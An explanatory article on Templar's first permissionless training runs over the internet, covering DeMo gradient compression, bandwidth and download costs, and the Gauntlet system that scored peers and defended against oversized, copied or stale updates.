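# Templar's first decentralized training runs: DeMo compression and the TEMPLAR-I model

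## Training over the internet and Templar's first attempts in late 2024

Templar was a project that paid strangers to train one language model together over the internet. It ran on Bittensor, a blockchain network that rewards machine-learning work with cryptocurrency. The project was permissionless, meaning that anyone who registered could take part, with no approval, identity check or control over their hardware. It began at the end of October 2024. Its first finished model, TEMPLAR-I, had 1.2 billion parameters, and the team reported on it in May 2025. Participants compressed their updates with DeMo, a method from the company Nous Research, so that they could send them over ordinary internet connections. By April 2026, Templar's founder, Samuel Dare, had left and the project's place on Bittensor had been renamed Teutonic, according to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on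 a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026).

### A training step, and the cost of sharing it

A language model is a very long list of numbers, its parameters, together with a procedure that uses them to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text. Training adjusts the parameters in small steps. In each step the model makes predictions on a batch of text, and the software computes the loss, a number that is high when the model gave low probability to the tokens that actually came next. The software then computes the gradient, which has one entry for every parameter: how much the loss would change if that parameter went up slightly. The optimizer is the rule that turns the gradient into a change of the parameters. The simplest rule is

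$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \alpha\, g_t$$

where θ stands for the parameters, g for the gradient and α for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step.

Any one batch is a small, noisy sample of the training text, so most optimizers do not follow the latest gradient alone. They keep a running average of past gradients, called momentum:

$$m_t = \beta\, m_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\, g_t$$

With β at 0.9, the newest gradient makes up a tenth of the average and older ones fade. AdamW, the standard optimizer for language models, also tracks how large each parameter's gradients have been and scales that parameter's steps accordingly.

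One graphics processor (GPU) is far too slow to train a large model, so developers split each batch of text across many GPUs. In data-parallel training, every GPU holds a full copy of the model and computes a gradient on its own share of the batch. The GPUs then exchange and average their gradients and all make the same change to the model, which keeps the copies identical. If the shares are equal, the average is exactly the gradient that a single GPU would compute over the whole batch.

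Training over the internet is difficult because the messages between GPUs are so large. A gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters, and every GPU has to send one at every step. *DeMo* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2024) reports 2,416.6 megabytes per GPU per step for a model of 1.18 billion parameters trained with AdamW. Links inside a data center can handle this. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) puts the fastest of them at 3.2 terabits per second, compared with 0.5 to 4 gigabits per second between the sites of its own internet run. For home users, Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) assumes an upload speed of about 60 megabits per second. Dividing the message size by each speed gives the following times.

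| Link | Speed | One 2.4 GB gradient | 20,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data center, fastest | 3.2 Tb/s | 6 milliseconds | 2 minutes |
| Between sites, fast | 4 Gb/s | 5 seconds | 27 hours |
| Between sites, slow | 500 Mb/s | 39 seconds | 9 days |
| Home upload | 60 Mb/s | 5 minutes | 75 days |

These times cover only the upload, not the download of everyone else's gradients or the training itself. Counting both upload and download, at 32 bits per entry, Epoch AI calculates that the largest model a home connection could synchronize in under ten minutes has about 600 million parameters, half the size of TEMPLAR-I.

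One way around this is to synchronize less often, as in DiLoCo, where each machine takes up to 500 steps before exchanging anything. DeMo still exchanges at every step but sends a much smaller message.

### Bittensor's part

Templar got its participants and money from Bittensor. *Bittensor Protocol* (2025), a critical study of the network, describes it as a marketplace where people earn rewards for contributing machine-learning models and evaluating other people's. The network consists of subnets, each with its own task and scoring rule; Templar's was Subnet 3. Its peers, which Bittensor calls miners, trained the model on their own hardware and submitted updates. Validators tested those updates and posted scores to the blockchain.

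A validator has to put up stake, which is tokens that it places at risk. According to Bittensor's *Understanding Incentive Mechanisms*, the blockchain combines the validators' scores, taking each validator's stake into account, and pays out tokens every 360 blocks. Validators earn tokens too, but a validator earns less if its scores differ from the consensus.

A peer's income therefore depends on its score, and a peer will raise its score by any means the rule leaves open. Bittensor tells people who set up subnets to plan for "miners' relentless tendency to optimize their scores" and to keep releasing fixes as new exploits turn up. Much of Templar's early trouble arose because a high score did not always reflect useful work.

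### One round

Templar trained in rounds. By the time of TEMPLAR-I, each round lasted 84 seconds, according to Learn Bittensor's subnet guide, *τemplar*. At the start of a round, each peer got its own randomly chosen portion of the training text, so that nobody could prepare the work in advance. The peer ran the current model on that text, computed a gradient and compressed it into a pseudo-gradient, a compact description of the proposed changes to the model's parameters.

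Each peer chose how much text to process. The team's own report, *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025), gives the standard training script's target as about 400,000 tokens per peer per round. The team made the rounds long enough for a single H100, then a top data-center GPU, to process more. Payment by results was meant to encourage peers to do more, and those who did tended to score better.

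At the end of the round came a short period in which every peer had to publish its pseudo-gradient. The validators ignored anything early or late. They tested a sample of the submissions and updated their scores, and the combined update then followed this formula:

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \alpha \sum_{k} w_k \Delta_k$$

Here Δ is the pseudo-gradient of peer k and w is its weight. In the TEMPLAR-I run, the fifteen peers with the highest scores each had a weight of one fifteenth. The rest had a weight of zero, though they could still earn tokens. No central machine had to send out the new model. Each peer was supposed to download the same fifteen pseudo-gradients and apply them to its own copy, so that all peers started the next round with the same parameters. Nothing forced them to, but a peer that combined the updates differently would drift away from the validator's model and get a lower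 score.

Anyone could register, but earning rewards was harder. Learn Bittensor warns that peers who ran only the standard code would lose their place on the subnet, and that succeeding required H100s and an excellent internet connection.

### Why storage buckets

Each of Templar's peers rented a bucket, a storage folder at a cloud provider, and wrote its pseudo-gradients there instead of sending anything directly to other peers. Templar Research's *Checkpoint-One* describes how a newcomer joined by creating a bucket and posting its location and read key on the blockchain. Anyone could then read the bucket's contents, but only its owner could write to it.

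Lidin and colleagues give three reasons for this arrangement. Buckets avoid the firewalls and other network complications that affect direct connections between strangers' computers. The provider timestamps each file, which makes it easy to enforce a deadline in a round of only 84 seconds. Large providers such as Cloudflare have servers around the world, so uploads and downloads can be reasonably quick from most places. A bucket also saves the peer upload bandwidth, since the peer uploads its update only once, however many others read it.

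The drawback was that all communication passed through the cloud provider, and Lidin and colleagues concede that the system could be no more reliable than that company. Miners on Subnet 38, a rival project on Bittensor, connected to each other directly. In *A Dive into Bittensor's Decentralized Training Subnets*, Kassab and Bloomberg (2024) considered Subnet 38's independence from a cloud provider an advantage.

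Anyone could join Templar, but its operation depended on a cloud company and on one validator. The validator with the most stake published the list of the top fifteen peers and stored the checkpoints, the saved copies of the model that late joiners and restarting peers needed. Lidin and colleagues call this a simplification that later versions could remove. Templar still used this arrangement in a much larger run, which trained a model with 72 billion parameters. Templar Research reported that validators ran out of memory during that run and that such failures could put peers out of sync.

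Because the read keys were public, a peer could also copy another peer's work instead of doing its own. The scoring system eventually had to account for this.

### Subnet 3 in the autumn of 2024

The best account from the time is a set of slides that Kassab and Bloomberg presented on 9 December 2024 for Crucible Labs, which was studying the subnets to decide how to direct Bittensor's rewards. According to the slides, Subnet 3 was registered on 31 October 2024, and Samuel Dare was the person behind it. Dare had been blockchain lead at the Opentensor Foundation, which developed Bittensor. The May 2025 report lists a larger group: Joel Lidin, Amir Sarfi, Evangelos Pappas and Dare at Templar, Eugene Belilovsky at Concordia University and the Mila institute, and Jacob Steeves, a co-founder of Bittensor, at the Opentensor Foundation.

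Other subnets had paid for training before Templar. Most ran competitions in which each miner trained a whole model alone and the best entries took the reward. On Subnet 9, the best known, the winner took nearly all of it and only six miners were left. Joint training of a single model was newer, but Subnet 38 had registered for that purpose on 4 September, eight weeks before Templar, and by December it was training a 1-billion-parameter model. Lidin and colleagues later described TEMPLAR-I as, to their knowledge, the first truly permissionless pre-training run of a large language model. Given Subnet 38's work, that claim is easier to defend if it means the first completed run rather than the first attempt.

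Two larger runs were under way or had just finished outside Bittensor. The startup Prime Intellect had trained the 10-billion-parameter INTELLECT-1 on 1 trillion tokens with hardware from 30 sponsors, as Jaghouar and colleagues reported. In early December, Nous Research was training a 15-billion-parameter model on machines from Oracle, Lambda Labs, Northern Data, Crusoe and the Andromeda Cluster, according to VentureBeat's *Nous Research is training an AI model*. Nous Research's *Announcing Nous Psyche on Solana* later reported that the run lasted more than 11,000 steps.

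Both were roughly ten times the size of anything Templar had tried, but their participants were hand-picked, with no token reward to chase and no reason to send junk. Kassab and Bloomberg, who had a professional interest in Bittensor, thought this let outside projects experiment quickly and at little risk, while subnets had to move carefully because they faced attackers from the first day. In December 2024, they predicted that the hostile setting would eventually produce sturdier systems.

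### The first version

Templar's first system worked quite differently from the round described above. According to Kassab and Bloomberg, miners trained on their assigned data and constantly uploaded compressed, randomly chosen slices of the model itself to Cloudflare buckets. Other miners downloaded slices as needed to stay roughly in sync. This constant streaming created heavy traffic, and the two analysts said most distributed training frameworks did not work that way.

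In TAO Daily's *Const and Sam Dare Discusses Covenant-72B Launch at Covenant AI’s TGIF*, Dare recalls that Steeves built the first version and that it resembled SPARTA, an experiment by the company Exo in which machines train separately and keep averaging small random subsets of their parameters. This account matches the slides on the design, though the article is less reliable on figures (it gives the 72-billion-parameter run about 1.1 billion tokens, while Templar Research had planned for 1.2 trillion). Dare also remembers that miners behaved unpredictably from the start, experimenting with the system and attacking it.

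Scoring was also different. Validators computed gradients themselves and ranked miners by how closely the miners' output matched their own. This can penalize good work, because a miner who processes twice as much text will produce a better update that looks less like the validator's. Lidin and colleagues make a similar objection to schemes that check a participant's work by recomputing it, which don't allow for participants who improve on the prescribed method. Templar later dropped the comparison and measured how much each update lowered the loss.

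That measurement only makes sense if everyone has the same model. The team learned this from an early experimental version in which, Lidin and colleagues report, they let the models of peers and validators drift partly apart. Allowing some drift can keep peers with slow connections from holding up the rest, and it lets a machine continue computing while its last update is still uploading.

Validators had difficulty scoring the result. A peer computes its update from its own parameters, but the validator tests that update on different parameters. If the loss barely falls, the peer may have done little work, or it may have done excellent work from a starting point that the validator did not share. The validator has no simple way to tell which, because the score is the same in both cases. An honest peer may also not be paid for an improvement that it measures on its own copy of the model.

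Lidin and colleagues give no figures or date for the experiment, so linking it to the slice-sharing version is a guess, though a reasonable one, because peers who exchange random slices never hold quite the same model. They concluded that synchronized models were critical once payment depended on comparing peers. They add that even methods that tolerate drift need peers to stay close together, which is harder to encourage without a single reference model. But synchronization meant that peers had to finish each stage of a round before starting the next, and Learn Bittensor lists the waiting as wasted computing time.

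The record of these weeks is incomplete. Kassab and Bloomberg give a model size of 1.2 billion parameters for a run in progress on 9 December. TEMPLAR-I was the same size, but it was probably a different run. Its 20,000 rounds of 84 seconds would take less than three weeks, and the team reported it in May, so it need not have started in December. Templar Research also calls TEMPLAR-I its "first successful" fully permissionless run, which suggests that earlier ones were unsuccessful.

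It is also uncertain when Templar adopted DeMo. Nous Research's paper on DeMo appeared at the end of November 2024. About ten days later, Kassab and Bloomberg's slides mention DeMo only as Nous Research's new optimizer and describe Templar as still trading slices of the model. Learn Bittensor's guide describes an attack on Christmas Day in which someone submitted pseudo-gradients with enormous values. If that wording is exact, peers had stopped sending slices by then, and the design changed in the two weeks between the slides and the attack. But the guide was written after the TEMPLAR-I run and may be using later terms for an earlier system. By May 2025, Lidin and colleagues were describing DeMo as the method that had produced TEMPLAR-I's pseudo-gradients.

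## DeMo: how Templar compressed its updates

Bowen Peng and Jeffrey Quesnelle of Nous Research and Diederik Kingma, then working independently, posted the first version of their paper on DeMo (Decoupled Momentum Optimization) on 29 November 2024. In February 2026, nine months after Templar reported on TEMPLAR-I, they and three new co-authors revised the paper, adding some less favorable results. They published the revision at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference.

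Quantization compresses a gradient by storing each number in fewer bits, while sparsification sends fewer numbers. Peng and colleagues point out that quantization can shrink a 16-bit number at most 16-fold, to one bit. Sparsification has no such limit, but discarding most of a gradient tends to damage training. DeMo, as Epoch AI notes, is a variant of sparsification. To limit the damage, each worker transforms its numbers before choosing which to send, and saves the rest for later.

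### One step of the algorithm

In ordinary data-parallel training, the GPUs average their gradients first, so they all have the same momentum. A DeMo worker (in Templar's case, a peer) skips the averaging and adds its own gradient to its own momentum:

$$m \leftarrow \beta m + g$$

The workers train on different text, so their momentums drift apart, which is what "decoupled" refers to. Their models stay identical because every worker applies the same combined update at the end of the step.

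The worker then cuts the momentum for each weight matrix into blocks of 64 × 64, or 4,096 numbers, and applies the discrete cosine transform (DCT) to each block. The DCT rewrites a block as a sum of 4,096 fixed wave patterns, ranging from a completely flat one to fine checkerboards. If B is the block, the strengths of the patterns are

$$C = P B P^\top, \qquad P_{ab} = c_a \cos\frac{\pi a (2b+1)}{128}$$

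where a and b run from 0 to 63, c₀ is 1/8 and every other c is √(1/32). This step loses no information, because PᵀCP gives back the original block.

The compression comes next. The worker keeps the k strengths with the largest absolute values and drops the others. It uploads the kept numbers together with their positions in the block. It also converts them back into ordinary momentum values and subtracts those from its own momentum:

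$$\hat{C} = \mathrm{top}_k(C), \qquad B \leftarrow B - P^\top \hat{C} P$$

Once the messages have arrived, each worker averages them position by position. Peng and colleagues divide by the number of workers that sent a value for that position, so a pattern that only one worker sent still counts at full strength. The worker then inverts the DCT to get Q, which has one entry for every parameter, and updates the model:

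$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(Q)$$

The sign function turns each entry into +1 or −1. Every parameter therefore moves by the same distance α, and Q determines only the direction. Peng and colleagues use this variant, called Signum, to improve convergence on language models. Signum is a crude substitute for AdamW's separate scaling of each parameter's steps, and it uses less memory because the worker does not have to store how large each parameter's gradients have been.

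Lidin and colleagues describe the same sequence for TEMPLAR-I, except that peers first rescaled every contribution to the same overall size to defend against attacks. Because of the sign step, each round's combined update was only a plus or a minus for each parameter, or about 150 megabytes for 1.2 billion parameters at one bit each. A peer that joined late could load an old checkpoint and replay the stored updates, so nobody had to save the full model very often.

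### What happens to the values left out

Without the subtraction, the small values might never get sent. Suppose a block had only two patterns, A and B, and the worker could send one per round. Each round's gradient adds 10 to A and 3 to B. If we ignore the decay factor β, the worker sends A in each of the first three rounds and resets it to zero each time, while B grows to 3, then 6, then 9. In the fourth round B reaches 12, which exceeds A's 10, so the worker sends B with all four rounds' contributions included.

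Without the subtraction, A would grow from 10 to 20, 30 and then 40. B would always be smaller, so the other workers would never receive it. They would also receive A's early contributions again in every later round.

Saving the left-out part for later is an older technique called error feedback. It normally requires a separate store of leftovers, but DeMo saves memory by keeping them in the momentum. The drawback is that contributions can arrive late. In the example, B's first contribution arrives three rounds late, so it is based on an older version of the model.

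The subtraction also changes the best value of β. With the usual 0.9, a leftover loses half its size in about seven rounds, which is far too soon when a worker sends fewer than 1% of its values at a time. Peng and colleagues suggest 0.999, which extends that time to about 690 rounds. In later tests on a model with 300 million parameters, they found that settings from 0.95 to 0.999 worked reasonably well and 0.995 worked best.

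They also varied how much of the sent values each worker subtracted, from nothing to the full amount, and concluded that subtraction was critical. The full amount may not be best, however, since they subtracted only a fifth when they compared values of β.

### Why cosine waves?

Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* explains the DCT by comparing it to the JPEG image format. Neighboring pixels in a photograph usually have similar colors, so a few broad waves can describe most of the picture, and JPEG saves space mainly by discarding fine detail. DeMo instead keeps the strongest waves, whether broad or fine, because always discarding the fine ones would bias the training.

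The analogy depends on neighboring entries of the momentum being similar, as pixels are. Peng, Quesnelle and Kingma conjectured that this was true of the momentum's large, "fast-moving" components, and that workers should apply those immediately while letting the small, noisy ones build up over time. They had no proofs, and wrote that "a large leap of faith was needed." In theory, the Karhunen-Loève transform would pack the most information into the fewest numbers, but it would require too much computation for billions of parameters. The DCT approximates it with much less computation. It uses the same fixed waves every time, so the receiver can decode a message without further information. Nous Research puts the computing overhead at less than 1% of training time.

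The revised paper gives some reason to doubt the JPEG explanation. Peng and colleagues compared DeMo with the DCT, with no transform, and with a random rotation of each block that changed at every step. The DCT beat no transform, but the random rotation did about as well as the DCT. A random rotation has no broad or fine waves and makes no use of similarity between neighboring values. Like the DCT, though, it makes each number sent affect the whole block. Without a transform, 32 numbers change only 32 of the block's 4,096 parameters and leave the rest for later steps. Peng and colleagues suggest that the transforms help by spreading updates more evenly. Templar's later tests also raised doubts about whether the DCT was needed.

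The revision also includes a proof that DeMo converges under standard assumptions, but the proof is weak evidence that it will do so at realistic settings, so the case for DeMo rests on experiments. The proof's bound includes a term for compression error that does not shrink with longer training if β and the number of workers are fixed. For 1.18 billion parameters, with k at 32 and β at 0.999, this term is millions of times larger than the limit on gradient size that the proof assumes.

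### The size of an upload

Keeping 32 of every 4,096 values is a 128-fold reduction in the number of values, but the reduction in bytes is much smaller. For their model of 1.18 billion parameters, Peng and colleagues report 110 megabytes per GPU per step, compared with 2,417 for AdamW, a 22-fold reduction.

The positions probably account for most of the difference. AdamW's uncompressed gradient takes about 2 bytes per entry. DeMo's 110-megabyte message contains about 9.2 million values, or about 12 bytes per value. A 4-byte number and an 8-byte position would total 12 bytes. Using six times as many bytes per value turns a 128-fold reduction in values into a 21-fold reduction in bytes. This breakdown is calculated from the published totals.

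Eight bytes is far more than a position needs, since 12 bits are enough to identify one position among 4,096, as Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025) note in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*. They give DeMo's message size as 10.01 megabytes for a model with 512 million parameters, which works out at 20 bits per value, with 12 for the position and 8 for the number itself. They also devised a code that cuts the position to about 9 bits. Three of the paper's four authors had worked on Templar's May 2025 report.

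It is less clear how much TEMPLAR-I's peers sent, because Lidin and colleagues don't give k, the block size or the message size. The best clue is *CCLoco*, Templar's post about a successor to DeMo, which describes tests that kept 0.8% of values "as in the DeMo" on a 1-billion-parameter model. That suggests 32 values per block of 64 × 64. If TEMPLAR-I used the same setting, a peer's upload was about 110 megabytes in the bulky format and about 23 in the compact one. On a home connection uploading at 60 megabits per second, these would take 15 and 3 seconds, compared with more than 5 minutes for an uncompressed gradient.

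The same post credits DeMo with reductions of "up to 500x," including quantization. That roughly matches a calculation that uses one byte per kept value and four per uncompressed value but omits the positions (128 × 4 = 512). Including 12-bit positions lowers the figure to about 205. The 85-fold reduction in the ICLR abstract matches a different setting, in which the 300-million-parameter model kept only 8 values per block.

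Nous Research later found that it could send only the sign and position of each kept value, without its size. This cut the messages to less than a third of their previous length.

### The size of the downloads

All these figures are for uploads. When GPUs average uncompressed gradients, they can add them together as they pass them along, so each GPU receives about the same amount of data however many take part. DeMo workers each choose different positions to send, and every worker collects all the messages separately, so the download grows with the number of workers.

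Templar combined the updates of fifteen peers each round. At 110 megabytes each, the updates totaled 1.65 gigabytes, about two-thirds the size of a single uncompressed gradient. Over 20,000 rounds, each peer would have downloaded 33 terabytes. The table applies these figures to 84-second rounds.

| Format, at k = 32 | One upload | Fifteen updates | Download at 100 Mb/s | Download at 500 Mb/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
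| 12 bytes per value | 110 MB | 1.65 GB | 132 seconds | 26 seconds |
| 2.5 bytes per value | 23 MB | 0.35 GB | 28 seconds | 6 seconds |

With the bulky format, a peer on a 100-megabit connection could not have finished its downloads before the round ended, even if it had done no training. Storage buckets did not solve this because they reduced only uploads.

Templar combined only the top fifteen, which at least kept the download from growing as more people joined. Even so, Templar wrote that communicating the compressed messages often took as long as the computing. In that case, a peer that cannot do both at once leaves its GPU idle half the time. Nous Research dealt with this on its own network by letting machines start the next step while the last step's updates were still arriving.

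Peng and colleagues acknowledge the limitation in their revised paper. With eight workers and k at 32, they calculate a 128-fold reduction in the data each worker sends but only a 16-fold reduction in what it receives. These ratios count the values but not their positions. With fifteen workers, the same calculation gives about an 8.5-fold reduction in received data. Their main experiment used 64 GPUs. If each GPU collected 110 megabytes from every other, it received about 7 gigabytes per step, almost three times the size of an uncompressed gradient.

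DeMo's designers say they built it mainly for a small number of data centers in different places. The GPUs inside each center would average their gradients over fast local links as usual, and each center would act as one large worker, using DeMo only to communicate with the others. With three or four such workers, the download stays small. Templar instead used DeMo between individual peers, where the downloads add up faster.

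A central server could also have reduced the downloads. The revised paper includes a version of the algorithm in which a server combines the messages and sends back only the final signs. For a model of TEMPLAR-I's size, each peer would download about 150 megabytes per round, regardless of the number of peers. But the peers would have to trust the server to combine the updates correctly, whereas Templar's peers could do it themselves.

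### Does the model learn as well?

The original DeMo paper's main experiment had very favorable results. Peng and colleagues trained OLMo-1B, an openly documented model design with 1.18 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens from Dolma, a public text collection. They used 64 H100 GPUs and processed about 4.2 million tokens per step for roughly 24,000 steps. They trained the model once with AdamW and several times with DeMo at different values of k.

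They then tested the models on three multiple-choice benchmarks. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. ARC-Easy has school science questions, and PIQA tests common sense about physical objects. Guessing would score 25% on the first two and 50% on PIQA.

| Method | Sent per step | Final loss | HellaSwag | ARC-Easy | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeMo, k = 32 | 110 MB | 2.63 | 48% | 55% | 70% |
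| DeMo, k = 8 | 28 MB | 2.64 | 47% | 52% | 69% |
| DeMo, k = 2 | 7 MB | 2.71 | 44% | 51% | 69% |
| DeMo, k = 1 | 3 MB | 2.76 | 41% | 52% | 69% |
| AdamW | 2,417 MB | 2.73 | 43% | 51% | 68% |

At k = 32, DeMo had a lower loss than AdamW and scored better on all three benchmarks. A loss 0.10 lower means the model gave the correct next token about 10% more probability on average. Even at k = 2, where it sent about 350 times less data than AdamW, DeMo had a slightly lower loss.

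DeMo's original advantage over AdamW is more likely to have come from a weak baseline than from throwing away more than 99% of each update. Peng and colleagues had left AdamW at the default settings that OLMo's developers had chosen for a much longer run. For the revision, they trained 300-million-parameter models on 20 tokens per parameter and tried eight learning rates for AdamW, along with five values of the setting that controls how it tracks gradient sizes. DeMo then did worse than AdamW after the same number of updates. The revised conclusion still describes DeMo as a "drop-in replacement" with "no noticeable slowdown in convergence," which is hard to reconcile with that result.

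Sarfi and colleagues found a similar gap. They trained 512-million-parameter models on 10 billion tokens with eight workers and tuned the settings for each method. AdamW reached a loss of 2.69 and DeMo 2.83, so the DeMo model gave the correct token about 13% less probability on average. DeMo also scored lower on all three benchmarks, including HellaSwag, where it got 32.4% against AdamW's 36.1%. When DeMo sent four times as many values, its loss rose slightly, to 2.86. Sarfi and colleagues were presenting a rival method and had an interest in DeMo looking weak, but their result agrees with the one DeMo's developers published.

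For training over the internet, comparing DeMo with other ways of saving bandwidth is a fairer test than comparing it with AdamW, since sending full gradients is hardly an option there. Peng and colleagues found that DeMo beat DiLoCo, in which workers synchronize less often, at about the same compression. Sarfi and colleagues got a lower loss with DiLoCo (2.76) than with DeMo, but each DiLoCo worker sent 84 gigabytes in all (512 megabytes 163 times), while each DeMo worker sent 24 gigabytes (10 megabytes 2,445 times).

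## Attacks, faults and the scoring system, December 2024 to spring 2025

On Christmas Day 2024, someone discovered that a single peer could disrupt Templar's whole training run by submitting pseudo-gradients with very large values. According to Learn Bittensor's guide, the developers stayed up for 48 hours fixing the problem, and the attack led to stronger defenses. The guide doesn't give the year, but it must have been 2024 because the guide names an 8-billion-parameter model as Templar's next goal, and Templar Research reports that the project had already trained models of that size when it launched its 72-billion-parameter run in September 2025.

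In late March 2025, TAO Times' *Alpha Tokens Pump* reported the team as saying that it had completed more than 200 runs and that training was now stable at 1.2 billion parameters. That is more than one run a day since the project began, so most of them must have been short. Gauntlet, the system that checked, ranked and paid the peers, came out of this period. Lidin and colleagues described it in May 2025 but did not date its parts, so it is unclear which ones the team added because of the Christmas attack.

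### Why one large update could take over

Suppose fifteen peers each send an update with two values. Fourteen honest peers send (3, 4), and one attacker sends the opposite multiplied by a thousand, (−3,000, −4,000).

| | As sent | Scaled to length 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Each honest update | (3, 4) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Attacker's update | (−3,000, −4,000) | (−0.6, −0.8) |
| Average of all fifteen | (−197, −263) | (0.52, 0.69) |
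| Signs of the average | (−, −) | (+, +) |

In the first column, the attacker outweighs everyone else and reverses the direction of the update. DeMo's final step, which keeps only the signs, limits how far the model moves but comes too late to correct the direction, so the model takes a normal-sized step the wrong way.

For TEMPLAR-I, the peers divided each update by its length before averaging:

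$$q_p \leftarrow \frac{q_p}{\lVert q_p \rVert_2}$$

Here q is the compressed update from peer p, and its length is the square root of the sum of its squared values. The peers who received an update scaled it themselves, so an attacker could not skip this step. In the second column, the attacker has one of fifteen votes and is outvoted.

Lidin and colleagues expected this scaling to have little effect on honest peers, since all of them train on random samples of the same text and their updates should be similar in length. They report that scaling greatly reduced the damage from faulty peers and did not slow training in a simulation where everyone cooperated, but they give no figures. They chose it over more sophisticated defenses because many of those add a lot of computation or slow training.

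Scaling limits an update's total length, but an attacker can still concentrate that length on a few values. If an honest update has a million equal values, each is 0.001 after scaling, and fourteen honest peers who agree add up to 0.014. An attacker who puts the full length into 5,000 of those values can make each about 0.0141, just enough to outweigh the honest peers on them. In this example, scaling reduces the share of the update an attacker can control from all of it to half a percent.

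The team later changed the rule and, in the 72-billion-parameter run, scaled updates relative to their median length (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026, *Covenant-72B*). That run used a different compression method with no sign step, so the length of the combined update affected how far the model moved.

### Measuring whether an update helped

Scaling does nothing about an update that is the right size but useless. Gauntlet's main test therefore measured each update's effect on the model. The validator computed the model's loss on a random sample of training text, D, made a small trial step in the direction the peer proposed, and computed the loss again:

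$$\mathrm{LossScore}_p(D) = L(\theta_t, D) - L\big(\theta_t - \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\Delta_p),\, D\big)$$

If the loss fell from 2.900 to 2.897, the score was 0.003. An update that raised the loss got a negative score. Testing on random text also penalized overfitting, where an update improves the model only on the text the peer trained on.

The trial step η was smaller than the learning rate α, because one peer's update is noisier than the average of fifteen. Lidin and colleagues found that larger trial steps produced more negative scores and inconsistent rankings.

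They also write that badly scaled updates often got poor loss scores. But they say the validator used only the signs in this test, as in training, and multiplying an update by a thousand does not change its signs. The Christmas attacker could have passed the loss test by sending a good update at a thousand times its normal size, so the test could not replace scaling.

The scores were also noisy. A peer working in the same way could get very different scores in consecutive rounds, and the validator had time to test only a few peers per round. The ranking within a round was more reliable, so Gauntlet used the ranking and ignored the size of the differences between scores.

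To combine rankings from many rounds, the team used a rating system for multiplayer games that Joshy presented in *OpenSkill* (2024). Each round counted as a game among the peers tested, ranked by their loss scores. As with chess ratings, a peer gained more by beating highly rated opponents. The team could therefore compare two peers who had never been tested in the same round. Lidin and colleagues call each peer's resulting rating the LossRating.

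### Copied and duplicated work

Because the storage buckets were public, a lazy peer could get a good loss score by downloading someone else's update and uploading it again before the deadline. Someone could also register several times and submit the same update under each name.

To discourage both, Gauntlet checked whether each peer had trained on its assigned portion of text. Peers had to include that portion but could add more text. A model usually improves most on text it has just trained on, so an honest update should lower the loss more on the peer's assigned text than on random text. A copied update should not show this difference on the copier's assigned text, because the peer that produced it trained on a different portion.

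The validator compared the two improvements and added the result to a running score, μ:

$$\mu_p \leftarrow \gamma\,\mu_p + (1-\gamma)\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\mathrm{LossScore}_p(D_p^{\mathrm{assigned}}) - \mathrm{LossScore}_p(D^{\mathrm{rand}})\big)$$

The sign is +1 if the update helped more on the assigned text and −1 if it helped more on the random text. The constant γ, between 0 and 1, determines how slowly old results fade. An honest peer will sometimes fail a comparison by chance, so the average is more informative than any single result. A peer that passes 80% of the time will end up with a μ of about 0.6, while a copier, which will pass about half the time, will end up near zero.

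Gauntlet then multiplied this by the rating:

$$\mathrm{PeerScore}_p = \mu_p \times \mathrm{LossRating}_p$$

A copier could therefore have an excellent LossRating and still end up with a score near zero.

Duplicates are harder to catch than copies. Someone with two registrations could train on both assigned portions of text, compute one update and submit it twice. That update would probably improve the model more on each assigned portion than on random text, so both registrations would pass. The published formulas don't compare uploads with each other. Lidin and colleagues present the assigned text as a solution to duplication, but they report no experiments on duplication or copying.

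### Late, missing and out-of-sync peers

Running the loss test on every peer would have taken too long, so Gauntlet also had faster checks that it could apply to many more peers. A peer failed if its update was missing, arrived outside the upload period or had the wrong format.

Another check tested whether the peer still had the same model as the validator. After the trouble with drifting models in an earlier version, the team wanted to find such peers quickly. Along with each update, a peer sent two parameters from each of the model's tensors (the blocks of numbers that make up its layers). The validator compared these N values with its own:

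$$\mathrm{SyncScore}_p = \frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|\theta_i^{\mathrm{validator}} - \theta_i^{\mathrm{peer}}\right|$$

Every round moved each parameter up or down by exactly α, so a peer that had missed one update would score 1, and the limit was 3. The score is a rough count of missed updates, because a parameter that goes up in one round and down in the next ends up where it started. If the directions were random, a peer could miss about 14 updates before its score reached 3.

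Each time a peer failed any of these checks, Gauntlet multiplied its μ by 0.75, so four failures left 0.75⁴, or 32%, of the original value. Gauntlet always checked the current top fifteen peers, so a top peer that stopped uploading would lose two-thirds of its score in less than six minutes. This dealt with what Learn Bittensor calls free-riding, where peers earned a good score, then switched off their machines and kept collecting rewards. If μ was already negative, however, the penalty improved it by bringing it closer to zero.

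Lidin and colleagues tested the loss rating in a simulation with three peers. One processed the default 400,000 tokens per round and another 800,000. The third paused early on for three rounds and then continued with an outdated model. The loss scores jumped around from step to step, but the ratings soon placed the peer with 800,000 tokens well ahead of the default peer, and the peer with the outdated model quickly fell behind.

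The loss rating penalized the third peer, which the sync check might have missed. A peer that has missed three updates has a SyncScore of about 3 at most, which is within the limit. The simulation was small and had no copiers or attackers, so it shows that the rating rewarded extra work and penalized outdated models, but not how well Gauntlet resisted deliberate cheating.

### Turning scores into pay

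Gauntlet subtracted the lowest PeerScore from everyone's, squared the results and paid each peer its share of the total:

$$x_p = \frac{(\mathrm{PeerScore}_p - \min \mathrm{PeerScore})^2}{\sum_k (\mathrm{PeerScore}_k - \min \mathrm{PeerScore})^2}$$

If two peers have scores of 2 and 1 after the subtraction, their squares are 4 and 1, so they get 80% and 20% of the money. Without squaring, they would get 67% and 33%.

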